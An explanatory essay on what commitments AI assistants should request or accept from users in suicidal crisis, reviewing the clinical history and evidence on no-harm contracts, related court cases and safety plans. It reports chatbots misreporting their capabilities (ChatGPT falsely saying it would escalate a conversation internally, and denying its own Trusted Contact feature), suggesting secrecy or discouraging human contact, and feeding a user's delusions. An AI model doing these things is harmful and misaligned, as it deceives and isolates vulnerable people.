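# Which commitments an AI assistant should request or accept from a user in crisis

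## The kinds of commitment that arise in a crisis conversation

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now hold conversations with people who are thinking about killing themselves. Either side may ask the other for an assurance, or offer one. Clinicians have long experience with some of these assurances, especially the no-harm contract, a spoken or signed agreement in which a patient promises not to harm or kill themselves. More recently, they have also used the safety plan, a short written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to turn to. Other assurances are newer, such as an assurance that the assistant will remember the conversation, which patients could usually take for granted with a therapist.

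In an invented case, a user tells an assistant late one evening that life has become unbearable. Before saying more, the user writes, "Promise you won't tell anyone." They talk for a while, and the user writes, "I promise I won't do anything tonight." The user's last message is "Will you be here tomorrow?"

Each of these messages asks for a commitment or gives one. A commitment here means anything one party tells another it will do, will not do or will allow, so that the other may rely on it. The definition deliberately covers any such statement that someone might reasonably plan their night around, whether or not a computer program can make a promise in the full moral sense.

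### Who commits, and to what

When the user says "Promise you won't tell anyone", they are asking the assistant to commit to silence. When they say "I promise I won't do anything tonight", they are committing to an outcome. This is a no-harm promise, the AI assistant's counterpart to the clinician's contract. With "Will you be here tomorrow?", the user is asking the assistant for an action. The exchange contains no permission, such as "you can tell my brother", and no commitment that the user made while calm to cover a possible later crisis.

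| Who commits | An outcome | An action | Silence | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | "I won't hurt myself tonight" | "I'll phone my sister at nine" | "I'll keep this between us" | "You can ask me about this again" |
| Assistant to user | "You'll be safe with me" | "I'll be here tomorrow" | "I won't tell anyone" | "You can stop whenever you like" |
| Calm self for the later self | "I'll never let it get that far again" | "When I stop sleeping, I'll ring my doctor" | (seldom arises) | "If it gets bad, tell my brother, even if I object" |

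The most important distinction is between committing to an action and committing to an outcome. A user who agrees to phone their sister at nine can simply do it, and by five past nine both of them will know whether it happened. This is a next-step agreement, an agreement to do one specific thing soon. "I won't do anything tonight" is a promise about an outcome. It sounds just as modest, but the user keeps it only if every hour until morning goes well, including hours when they may feel quite different from how they feel now.

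Some chatbots have prompted users to make the commitment to silence listed in the table. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had thoughts of suicide or a wish to be dead in the past year. The researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever discouraged them from talking to other people or suggested keeping something secret, encouraged something harmful, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Overall, 54.0% reported at least one of these three behaviours, as did 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts. These figures rely on people's recollections over a year, and the survey cannot show whether the chatbots made anyone worse.

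Assistants also make commitments that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model reply to a user who prefers chatbots to people. The reply steers the user towards human company but also includes the phrase "I can be here anytime". Most readers would take this as politeness, but a person in crisis may well hear a promise to be there tomorrow.

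Someone who gives permission while calm may want to withdraw it during a crisis, which is also why such commitments are attractive. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs peer groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that group members wanted to name somebody to reach out to "while they were thinking clearly" (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

### What makes something a promise

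Only some of what a user says about the coming night is a promise, and the easiest way to tell the forms apart is to ask what has gone wrong if things turn out otherwise. A user who says "I think I'll be safe" and then is not safe has made a mistaken prediction. One who says "I'm going to stay at my mother's" and then stays home has changed an intention, which people often do without wronging anyone. A plan ("if it gets bad I'll go downstairs, and if that doesn't help I'll call Sam") can fail, and then it needs revising. Consent is different because it allows someone else to act. It doesn't predict anything or oblige the person to do anything, and the person can ordinarily take it back.

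Someone who breaks a promise has let another person down and owes them an explanation, which isn't true of the other kinds of commitment. This makes promises useful in most of life, but in a suicidal crisis it gives a person who has had a terrible night a reason to hide it from whoever they promised. If they had only made a prediction that turned out wrong, they would just have to report what happened.

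A user's words also count as a promise only if the user understands what they are promising and has some control over whether it happens. A user who has been drinking or has not slept for days may not understand well enough. Even a lucid user may not have enough control, because people cannot decide in the evening how strong an urge will be at four in the morning.

The person must also be free from pressure. An assistant cannot detain anyone, but a user may believe that it will end the chat or that someone will send the police unless they say the right thing. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of respondents said one reason they used AI was fear of what might happen if they told a professional. One wrote that a hospital admission would leave nobody to watch a husband with Alzheimer's. A user in that position may say "I promise I won't do anything" mainly to be left alone.

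Finally, a promise needs a recipient who can hold the promiser to it or release them from it. A friend expecting a call at midnight can say "don't worry, go to sleep", and the obligation ends. An assistant can produce the words of acceptance or release, but it is not waiting for the call, and the next conversation may contain no trace of this one. So the main weakness of the user's no-harm promise is its recipient. The assistant's promise of secrecy has a suitable recipient in the user, who could release the assistant at any time, but what the assistant says in a chat does not bind the company that stores it.

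People keep promises they make to the dead, to God and to themselves, and a user may likewise find that typing a promise to an assistant strengthens their resolve. The force of such a promise comes entirely from the user. It gives the assistant no hold over the user and no extra reason to think the danger has passed.

Requesting a commitment is a different act from accepting one. An assistant that asks "can you promise me you'll stay safe tonight?" chooses the subject, applies some pressure and signals the preferred answer. If the user volunteers the same promise, there is no pressure from the assistant, and a flat refusal to hear it could feel like a rebuff. Accepting a promise can mean acknowledging what the user said and how hard it may have been to say, or it can mean relying on the promise and no longer asking about danger. An assistant can acknowledge a promise without relying on it.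 When the user asks for a commitment, as with "promise you won't tell anyone", the assistant has to agree or decline, and the user may well take a change of subject for agreement.

### Ideation, attempt and the course of a crisis

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. Clinicians call it passive when the person wishes to be dead, or not to wake up, and active when they think about killing themselves. A suicide attempt is a potentially injurious act directed at oneself with some intent to die. The act still counts as an attempt if the person is ambivalent about dying, as many are. Self-injury without any intent to die is a separate behaviour, though the two often occur in the same people and self-injury is linked to a higher risk of later suicide.

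Suicidal thoughts are far more common than attempts, and attempts are far more common than deaths. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which 20.4% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians have structured instruments for judging severity, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, but even with these they cannot say with certainty who will make an attempt. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, and most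 assistants do not have that history.

Acute risk can also change quickly, from a passive wish to die to active planning and back again within hours. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation. A user who says "I won't do anything tonight" may be sincere at eleven o'clock and still be at risk at three. But if the worst of a crisis often passes, something that helps a person through a few hours is very valuable, and this is the best reason for taking small, near-term agreements seriously.

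### How many users raise suicide

The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. NPR estimates from these data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI has published no newer percentage, but its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a user base of more than 900 million a week. If the 0.15% share still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have conversations with those explicit indicators, though this is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two dates.

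OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the percentage considerably, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will flag some people wrongly. If one user in a thousand truly belongs in the count, and the detector finds them all but also flags one in a thousand of everybody else, about half the people it flags will be errors. The user count can also be too low, because it covers only explicit signs, which many people in despair don't show.

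The definition of a mental health conversation can affect prevalence estimates even more than the choice of detector. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% were mental health conversations if a real person had to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% if any mental health content was enough, a 23-fold difference. They did not count suicide separately, so their study cannot be used to check OpenAI's number, but it is a good reason not to rely on the second digit of any such estimate.

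The commitments these users ask for depend partly on who they are and whether they tell anyone else. In a survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, weighted to represent the population, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 63.3% of those had told nobody about it. Among adults, Varadarajan and colleagues found that the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), compared with 30.7% for being unable to afford professional help. Most people in that sample were already in treatment. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

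People in crisis do not seem to prefer chatbots to human help in general. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn, and chatbots ranked below friends and family, and below professionals. The sample is tiny, and people may not act on their stated intentions. Still, 16.3% of respondents to the larger survey said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal ideation in the past year.

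### How an assistant differs from a clinician

A clinician who hears "promise you won't tell anyone" has obligations that limit what they can promise. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians take on a duty of care, with enforceable legal boundaries for when and how to act, and that AI systems do not. An assistant has no licence to lose and cannot itself be held accountable. What the company behind it owes users is a separate question. A California court has coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

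An assistant also may not remember what a user told it in an earlier chat. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that it was still researching what to do when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. It has since introduced "safety summaries" that carry some earlier context forward, with limits on how much and for how long. A participant in a study by Varadarajan and colleagues said that ChatGPT often forgets what it has heard, and that this makes them feel worse. An assistant that says "I'll check on you tomorrow," as a nurse might, may be promising a follow-up that its software has no way to make.

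An assistant can do little or nothing outside the chat. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper rather than giving them a phone number. OpenAI does send parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use, and in May 2026 it added Trusted Contact, an optional alert to someone the user has chosen in advance. Users also can't rely on the assistant to tell them accurately what it can do. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through the transcripts of Allan Brooks, a man whose delusions ChatGPT had fed for weeks. When Brooks wanted to report this, ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review by OpenAI, one of several assurances that Adler calls false promises. ChatGPT can also understate what is available. When an NPR producer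 asked it about Trusted Contact, it first suggested she was thinking of another app.

The company that runs the assistant can also read the chat. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Such conversations lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. A user who types "promise you won't tell anyone" may believe that no person can read the conversation, and an assistant that answers "I promise" reinforces that belief.

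## The no-harm contract in clinical practice: origin, spread and evidence

For decades, clinicians asked suicidal patients to make much the same promise that a user makes by typing "I won't do anything tonight". They called it a no-harm contract, a no-suicide contract or a contract for safety. It grew out of a procedure that its inventors did not consider a promise.

### A way of judging risk

Drye, Goulding and Goulding (1973), in *No-Suicide Decisions*, described a quick way for patients with any suicidal ideas to assess, for themselves and for the clinician, how much danger they were in. The clinician first asked about self-destructive thoughts and fantasies. The patient then considered the sentence "No matter what happens, I will not kill myself, accidentally or on purpose ..." If the patient could not agree to this without reservation, the clinician asked what would make the sentence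 acceptable. The patient might, for example, replace "at any time" with two weeks or one hour, according to Goin (2003), in *The “Suicide-Prevention Contract”*, a column she wrote as president of the American Psychiatric Association. The shorter the period a patient could accept, the more danger they appeared to be in.

The three therapists wanted "a decision rather than a promise or agreement with the evaluator". According to Roberts in *No-suicide contracts*, they preferred "I will" to "I promise" because "I promise" sounded like a child's empty answer to a demanding parent. A patient whose decision no longer holds can also say so without having broken a promise.

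Drye and the Gouldings reported complete success with about 600 patients but, as Roberts points out, did not describe them further. They also surveyed 31 counsellors about 266 seriously suicidal patients. The counsellors reported 20 suicides or serious attempts in cases where they had not used the method and 4 in cases where they had.

None of this can show that the method prevented a death. Suicide is rare even among people in danger, so 600 survivors may be unremarkable. At the rate Litman estimated for people at high risk, about 21 of 600 patients would die in two years, or less than one a month on average. The significance of zero deaths therefore depends on how long the patients were followed and how ill they were. The clinicians also acted on the answers, so if a patient refused to say the sentence, was closely supervised and survived, the supervision may be why.

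The record also doesn't show that the method was good at distinguishing safe patients from unsafe ones. If one patient in a hundred would die during the follow-up, a clinician who cleared patients by tossing a coin would still be right for about 99% of those cleared. The counsellors' tally at least includes a comparison, but nobody assigned patients to the method at random. Counsellors who used it may have been more skilled or tried it with patients who were easier to reach.

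More than thirty years later, Drye reported in *No Suicide Decision* (2005), a letter to a psychiatric newspaper, that therapists around the world had used the procedure with only four known deaths. He did not give the number of patients, and his total would omit any deaths that nobody reported.

### From assessment to paperwork

Drye also wrote in his letter that his procedure "is not a contract" and that he agreed entirely with the warnings against contracts. By then the distinction had little influence on clinical practice. Goin complained that a guide to evaluation had turned into an agreement that some clinicians believed would control or prevent suicide.

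Drye and the Gouldings had designed their procedure for outpatients who already had a good relationship with a therapist. Other clinicians began using it in emergency departments and hospital wards, where patient and clinician might have only just met. In some places, staff treated the patient's answer much like a test result when deciding on admission. They sent home patients who could "contract" to be safe at home and admitted those who could contract only to be safe on the ward, sometimes without close observation.

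By the late 1990s a clinician could be disciplined for not obtaining a no-harm contract. *No-Suicide Contracts as a Suicide Prevention Strategy* (Kroll, 2007), an article in Psychiatric Times, describes a psychologist whom the Minnesota Board of Psychology censured for not obtaining one from a patient who had threatened suicide but made no attempt. Kroll, a psychiatrist, sent a postcard questionnaire to 514 psychiatrists in the state to find out whether they followed the standard the board was enforcing.

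*Use of No-Suicide Contracts by Psychiatrists in Minnesota* (Kroll, 2000) reports that 152 of the 267 psychiatrists who replied (57%) used contracts, mostly spoken ones. Use was highest among those within five years of finishing residency, at 76%, compared with 50% among those with eleven or more years in practice. Of the 152 who used contracts, 62 (41%) had had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after entering into one.

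The 41% is the share of psychiatrists who had seen at least one suicide attempt after a contract during their careers, not the share of contracts that failed. A psychiatrist who had made three hundred contracts and seen one attempt counted the same as one who had made two contracts and seen one attempt. Kroll acknowledged that he had no corresponding figure for psychiatrists who did not use contracts. His survey does show that suicide attempts after such agreements are common enough for about two in five of these psychiatrists to have encountered one.

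Hospitals used contracts even more than individual psychiatrists did. For *No-Suicide Contracts to Prevent Suicidal Behavior in Inpatient Psychiatric Settings*, Drew surveyed psychiatric inpatient units in Ohio and found contracts in 66 of 84 hospitals (79%). In all but one of the 66, nurses negotiated the contracts, generally after a patient had voiced suicidal thoughts or self-harmed. Kroll describes other inpatient services where every patient initialled a contract on admission, along with the laundry list, the smoking policy and the meal schedule.

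He also describes a rural crisis line whose counsellors could not end a suicide call until they had extracted a promise. One caller, who had never posed a serious threat of suicide, began ringing three or four evenings a week and held out for an hour or two before agreeing. The programme eventually changed the rule.

Schools also adopted the contract. *No-Suicide Contracts with Suicidal Youth* (Hansen, Heath and colleagues, 2012) quotes 2002 advice from the National Association of School Psychologists that contracts "have been shown to be effective in preventing youth suicide". The advice cited no research. A student who refused to sign was automatically classed as high-risk. Hansen and colleagues' survey at a 2010 youth suicide prevention conference in Utah had 229 respondents. About half of the 196 who had worked with suicidal young people had made such a contract, but only eight of all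 the respondents knew of a written policy on how to do it. Several used contracts because they believed that research had long supported the practice.

### What the studies found

Much of the research on no-harm contracts consists of opinion surveys, and their results conflict. Davis and colleagues surveyed 135 patients admitted to hospital with suicidal ideation. Most rated contracts favourably, though patients with several past attempts rated them less favourably. Bartlett, in *The Efficacy of No-Suicide Contracts With Clients in Counseling*, asked outpatients who had been suicidal during treatment to compare 22 methods, and contracts came last. Because patients can like an ineffective procedure or dislike a helpful one, these surveys mainly show how patients feel about being asked for a contract.

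Busch and colleagues examined the records of 14 inpatients who had died by suicide or made serious attempts, and found that 7 had made informal no-harm agreements with staff. In a later series of 76 inpatient suicides, 28% of the patients had made one. A contract therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but researchers can't tell from these records whether contracts lower the risk, because the records cover only patients who died by suicide or made serious attempts. They would also need to know how many other inpatients had contracts.

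Drew (2001), in *Self-harm behavior and no-suicide contracting in psychiatric inpatient settings*, reviewed 650 records from two Ohio hospitals, including those of patients who had not harmed themselves. Thirty-one patients (4.8%) had harmed themselves, and about half of those had expressed suicidal intent. The odds of self-harm were 7.43 times as high for patients with a contract as for those without one.

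The worse outcomes among patients with contracts may reflect which patients were asked for them. In Drew's earlier survey, the Ohio nurses said they asked for contracts when a patient seemed to be in danger. If so, patients with contracts would do worse even if the contracts had no effect, a problem known as confounding by severity. An invented example with realistic totals shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose contracts have no effect, and staff who judge risk well get them from the 140 patients they fear for most. If 20 of those 140 harm themselves, compared with 11 of the other 510, the odds ratio is about 7.6.

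Drew's analysis strongly suggests that this happened, because patients under tighter restrictions also had higher odds of self-harm (odds ratio 2.47). Staff probably restricted the patients they were worried about and asked those same patients for contracts. Drew likewise wrote that a contract probably reflected the staff's view that the patient was at high risk. She found no sign that contracts prevented self-harm.

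*Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* (Chammas, Januel and Bouaziz, 2022) reverses one of her figures. She found that about 65% of the patients who harmed themselves had a contract, but the paper reports that 65% of patients with contracts went on to harm themselves. In the invented example above, 20 of the 31 patients who self-harmed (65%) had contracts, but only 14% of the patients with contracts self-harmed.

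The most favourable outcome data come from a Utah psychiatric unit for children and adolescents. Jones and colleagues compared the two and a half years before the unit introduced a structured contracting system with the three and a half years after. The share of patients involved in a suicidal incident fell from 1.94% to 0.17%, but the counts were small, with seven incidents before and one after. The system also involved much more than a promise. Staff followed a decision tree, kept monitoring everyone, and let younger children earn fewer restrictions through their behaviour. Any of these measures, or an unrelated change on the unit over the six years, could have produced the improvement.

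Mishara and Daigle studied calls to two suicide prevention centres, where 68% of callers made some form of contract. The researchers counted 54% of these contracts as kept, meaning that the caller had made an agreed follow-up call. They had no way of checking whether callers had kept the promise to stay safe.

Kelly and Knudson (2000), in *Are no-suicide contracts effective in preventing suicide in suicidal patients*, looked for evidence on behalf of primary care doctors and found nothing solid. Range, Campbell and colleagues (2002), in *No-Suicide Contracts*, were the most sympathetic reviewers. They thought a contract could strengthen the bond between patient and therapist, ease communication and lower anxiety, but could also anger the patient, bring coercion into therapy or give the clinician false security. They wanted professionals trained to write contracts that were specific to the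 person, positively worded and worked out together, which would bring a contract closer to a plan.

Later reviewers were harsher, although the evidence had barely changed. Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner (2005), in *The case against no-suicide contracts*, found "no empirical support for their effectiveness" and proposed a commitment to treatment statement instead, in which the patient agrees, for example, to attend sessions and speak honestly. Lewis's *No-harm contracts* (2007) found no data in favour and, in Roberts's summary, some data suggesting possible harm. McMyler and Pryjmachuk (2008), in *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?*, reviewed 23 publications, only ten of which reported empirical research. They found a lack of quantitative support, strong opposition from both patients and nurses, and a danger that clinicians would press patients into contracts for the clinicians' own protection.

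### What "ineffective" can mean

Calling no-harm contracts ineffective might mean that nobody has shown they work, or that researchers have tested them properly and found no benefit. People also use the word while hinting that contracts make patients worse. These claims need different evidence, and writers often move between them without noticing.

McMyler and Pryjmachuk, for example, report a lack of evidence in their abstract, but Hansen and colleagues quote the article itself as calling contracts "at best, ineffective and, at worst, harmful". The review *Recent advances in understanding and managing self-harm in adolescents* describes them as "shown to be ineffective". *Suicide planning type interventions as an evidence based alternative for no-suicide contracts* (Garbacka and Bzowska, 2024) is more careful. It allows that contracts may work for some individuals and concludes that there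 is too little quantitative evidence to call them clinically effective.

Garbacka and Bzowska are about right. Nothing in the record shows that no-harm contracts prevent suicide or suicide attempts. After fifty years, this lack of evidence is a serious reason to doubt a practice that clinicians have relied on when deciding which patients to send home.

To show that contracts do not work, a trial would have to compare patients given a contract with patients given the same care without one, and be large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. If it counted deaths, and 2% of patients would otherwise die during the study, it would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Attempts are more common, so a trial that counted them would need fewer patients. Some psychiatrists thought it unethical to randomise suicidal patients, but Kroll called for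 a trial in 2000. In 2017, Bryan and colleagues randomised soldiers to contracts or crisis response plans (handwritten cards of warning signs, coping steps and contacts), so their trial cannot show whether a contract is better than no contract.

The evidence that contracts do harm is weaker than the confident wording of the claim suggests. Drew's odds ratio does not establish it, for the reasons given above. Edwards and Sachmann, in *No-suicide contracts, no-suicide agreements, and no-suicide assurances*, surveyed 420 mental health practitioners and found several ways in which contracting might hurt patients and practitioners, but a survey of practitioners does not measure how often this happens. *Safety Planning*, a review of care on the day of discharge, raises the possibility that patients will hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing a clinician they have made a promise to. This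 is plausible, and there are individual cases of false reassurance. Nobody has measured how much harm contracts cause overall, or compared it with any good they may do when used by a therapist who knows the patient well.

No-harm contracts are a poor choice even if nobody ever proves that they hurt people, because they have no demonstrated benefit and could plausibly crowd out useful care. A contract takes almost no effort to obtain, so its main danger is that it replaces something better, such as a full assessment, a plan, or another ten minutes of conversation.

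### Contracts in court

Many clinicians have written "patient contracts for safety" in their notes, believing this would protect them if the patient died. The word "contract" encourages that belief, but a no-harm contract has little in common with an enforceable one. A valid contract needs legally competent parties, and a patient who is psychotic, intoxicated or severely depressed may not be competent. There is also no useful remedy for breach because, as Goin noted, no legal action can restore a patient's life.

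American courts have mostly focused on the quality of care rather than the contract. In *Stepakoff v. Kantar* (1985), Massachusetts' highest court sided with a psychiatrist whose patient had died. Under their pact, the patient was to contact the psychiatrist when he felt suicidal, and he had done so several times. Each contact gave the psychiatrist another chance to assess him. In *Cox v. Willis-Knighton Medical Center*, a Louisiana court also found for the doctor, without commenting on the "stay-alive contract" in the treatment plan.

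*Durney v. Terk* (2007), a New York case, concerned a patient who died a week after leaving hospital. His wife testified that he had hesitated when staff asked him to contract for safety, and the jury found the psychiatrist at fault for discharging him despite that hesitation. An appeal court reversed the verdict because the decision to discharge had rested on a wider professional assessment, in effect declining to make discharge depend on the patient's answer.

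A contract can even add to a clinician's obligations. In *Reid v. Altieri*, a Florida case from the same year, a hospital discharged a man under a contract for safety, and his family agreed to bring him back if the suicidal thoughts returned. They brought him back, but the hospital turned him away. After his death, a jury found both the physician and the hospital negligent. The family's expert implied in testimony that the contract had increased their responsibility, since the patient's side had kept to it.

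Contracts have also been used against patients. In *Hobart v. Shin*, an Illinois doctor accused of negligent prescribing argued that the patient shared the blame for her death. Her psychiatrist testified that she had agreed to a no-suicide contract and could have called at any time. The state's supreme court accepted that a doctor may use this defence unless the patient was too ill to be held responsible. In *Jane Doe v. Travelers Insurance Company*, an insurer refused to pay for a hospital stay partly because the patient had been willing to contract for safety, although her admitting clinician considered her a serious suicide risk. The courts ruled for the patient.

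### Current guidance and continued use

The American Psychiatric Association's 2003 guideline, which Goin quotes, says that a contract cannot replace careful assessment and that a patient's willingness to agree to one does not prove the patient can go home. It advises against contracts with patients who are agitated, psychotic, impulsive or intoxicated. It also advises against them in emergency settings and with newly admitted or unknown inpatients, because any value they have depends on an established relationship. An AI assistant meeting a distressed user for the first time is in much the same position as an emergency doctor but has less information.

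Ten years later, Hoffman (2013) repeated these restrictions in *Contracting for Safety*, an advisory for Pennsylvania's patient safety authority, because she kept meeting staff who had not heard of them. She found 44 incident reports from the state's health facilities that used the phrase "contract for safety". In eight of them, the patient had agreed to a contract and then self-harmed, in one case almost immediately, and at least one patient died. Incident reports record things that went wrong, so these figures can't show how often contracts fail. Hoffman did not call for a ban, but she wanted clinicians who use contracts to do so only within long-standing therapeutic relationships and alongside a full assessment. Kroll (2007) similarly argued that, without good evidence either way, nobody could say a contract should never be used.

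More recent guidance has focused on alternatives to the contract. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had suggested the crisis response plan as an alternative, according to Roberts. Its 2019 requirements, summarised in its *R3 Report Issue 18* (2019), cover screening, assessment, the safety of the surroundings, follow-up care and safety planning. Moura (2025), in *Suicide Prevention Month*, reports that a new suicide prevention goal would replace the old one for hospitals from January 2026, but not for behavioural health organisations. The American military has also moved from contracts towards commitment-to-treatment statements.

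It is harder to say how many clinicians still use contracts. *Safety Planning* reports that safety plans have "largely replaced" them. Chammas and colleagues, writing a year later, say nurses on psychiatric wards still widely use contracts, but their figure, 79% of Ohio's psychiatric units, matches the one from Drew's survey in the 1990s. In Edwards and Sachmann's survey, published in 2010, 85% of practitioners had used spoken assurances from patients and 37% had used written contracts. *Health Professionals Facing Suicidal Patients*, from 2018, also found 37% of health professionals willing to consider written contracts. Both surveys suggest that written contracts have become a minority practice. Asking for a spoken assurance may well last longer, since it needs no form and many clinicians who do it would not call it a contract.

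Clinicians still use no-harm contracts after two decades of warnings, and the usual explanation is that contracts relieve the clinician's own anxiety. Psychiatric Times' *The Suicide Prevention Contract* (2011) attributes the continued reliance on them to anxiety about suicide, which is rare, catastrophic and nearly impossible to predict. *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* makes a similar point about clinicians who fear both missing a danger and being held liable for it. Nurses in one study that Hoffman cites used contracts to protect themselves from liability and to make up for scarce services. In Kroll's survey, 35 of the 152 psychiatrists who used contracts did so even though they did not think contracts helped.

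## Asking a user for a no-harm promise, and answering one that is offered

Since the clinical evidence cannot settle whether asking for a no-harm promise does any good, the case against asking has to rest partly on argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Acute distress impairs a person's capacity to promise.
2. Asking for the promise puts pressure on them.
3. Someone who has promised has a reason to hide a relapse.
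4. Whoever receives the promise becomes less watchful.
5. The promise rules out an act but gives the person no help in avoiding it.
6. Only the person in crisis gives anything.
7. Therefore, an assistant should not ask for the promise.

### How strong the premises are

In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, describes how a suicidal person's attention narrows to escaping the pain and how hard it becomes to remember getting through earlier crises. Kroll noted in his Psychiatric Times article that psychosis or drinking can make a promise even less trustworthy. But many people who mention suicide to an assistant are neither psychotic nor drunk, and some have had suicidal thoughts for years and can discuss them calmly.

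The point about capacity might also rule out asking a user to phone a friend, since they may be too distressed to agree to that too. I think a user can be too distressed to make a no-harm promise but still able to agree to the call, because phoning a friend now takes only a few minutes of clarity.

Kroll warned in *Use of No-Suicide Contracts by Psychiatrists in Minnesota* that a patient pressed for a contract by a near stranger might see "a clinical retreat into legalisms" instead of concern. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, a scoping review, found that patients with a stronger therapeutic relationship consistently felt less coerced. An assistant has no such relationship with a new user to soften the request. Clinicians are right to ask directly about suicide, which could also be called a form of pressure, but a request for a promise differs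 in having only one acceptable answer.

Social worker Stacey Freedenthal (2013), in *The Case Against No-Suicide Contracts*, also worries that a client who has promised not to attempt suicide may hide a later attempt. This would matter even if it were rare, because the clients with something to hide are the ones who have got worse. A user who feels ashamed in front of an AI assistant can stop using it altogether.

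In a comment on Freedenthal's article, a bereaved parent described a contract their daughter had made with an aunt. The daughter died two and a half months later. The parent hadn't known about the contract or an earlier attempt, and learned of the contract only when a son found it in a drawer. A single comment can't establish what the aunt was thinking, but it suggests how an agreement between two people can take the place of telling someone else.

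The premise about help seems strongest to me because it doesn't require guessing about anyone's psychology. Freedenthal contrasts committing not to act on suicidal thoughts with finding ways not to act on them. Barbara Stanley, who developed the safety plan with Gregory Brown, makes the same contrast in HCPLive's *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement*. She says a plan gives patients something to do "other than to just white-knuckle it". Some contracts include an action, such as going to an emergency department, but then the action is the useful part, and a clinician could keep it and drop the promise.

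Stanley also objects that both sides of a real contract give and receive something, while in a no-harm contract the clinician gives nothing. Patients tell her that the contract helps the institution or the clinician feel better. Her objection is weak as a point about promises in general, because people often owe what they promised without getting anything back, as when someone offers a friend a lift home. It is stronger as a reason to ask whom the promise is for. A clinician could at least offer another appointment in return, but *Empty Commitments* (2026) points out that an assistant can offer a later action only if it has some means of performing it.

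These premises are enough to justify not asking for the promise only because nobody has shown that asking helps. If a good trial found that asking prevented suicide attempts, most of these premises would become reasons to ask carefully.

### The best case for asking

Roberts describes an elderly man with bipolar II disorder who had a detailed suicide plan but had taken no steps towards carrying it out. He agreed to contact his psychiatrist, his wife or the emergency services if his suicidal thoughts worsened, which Roberts counts as a no-suicide contract. He stayed at home, and the thoughts faded with therapy and medication. Roberts also notes that commitment strategies are effective and heavily used in dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment often given to people with repeated suicidal behaviour.

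A defender can add that asking for the promise shows the person that somebody wants them alive, that the promise may help them get through the worst hours, and that the listener learns something important if they refuse. In *Clinician's Attitudes toward No-Suicide Agreements* (Davidson, 1995), 46 psychologists judged such agreements highly appropriate for moderately suicidal patients and expected them to help patients postpone suicide. Postponement could matter a great deal, since the worst of a crisis often passes.

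The defender is right that connection matters. *Suicidal patients’ experiences regarding their safety during psychiatric in-patient care*, a review of 20 studies, found that patients' sense of safety depended on connection, protection and control. Asking for a promise may offer some connection but take away some control. It is less clear that a closer bond prevents attempts. *The relationship between the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy and suicidal experiences* found three studies that tracked the bond against later suicidal behaviour. In one, changes in the bond did not predict attempts across all clients, but among those in suicide-focused therapy, attempts fell as clients felt more able to do the work of therapy. A listener can also express concern without asking for anything in return, as Kroll suggests.

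Roberts's patient is a better example of a next-step agreement than of a no-harm promise, because he had committed himself to contacting particular people if things got worse. He also had no access to lethal means and welcomed his psychiatrist's contact with his wife. Davidson recorded only psychologists' expectations that a promise would gain time, and a next-step agreement could gain the same hours while giving the person something to do.

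Kroll partly accepts the claim that a refusal reveals risk. A patient may refuse as a way of telling the clinician how serious things are, and it would be negligent to ignore that. But patients also refuse because they are testing the relationship or resisting control, and some agree so that nobody will interfere. Taking a yes as reassurance assumes that someone prepared to die would hesitate to lie about it. Kroll described the two resulting errors in 2000. A clinician may relax precautions because a suicidal patient agrees, or take excessive ones because a patient who is not suicidal refuses.

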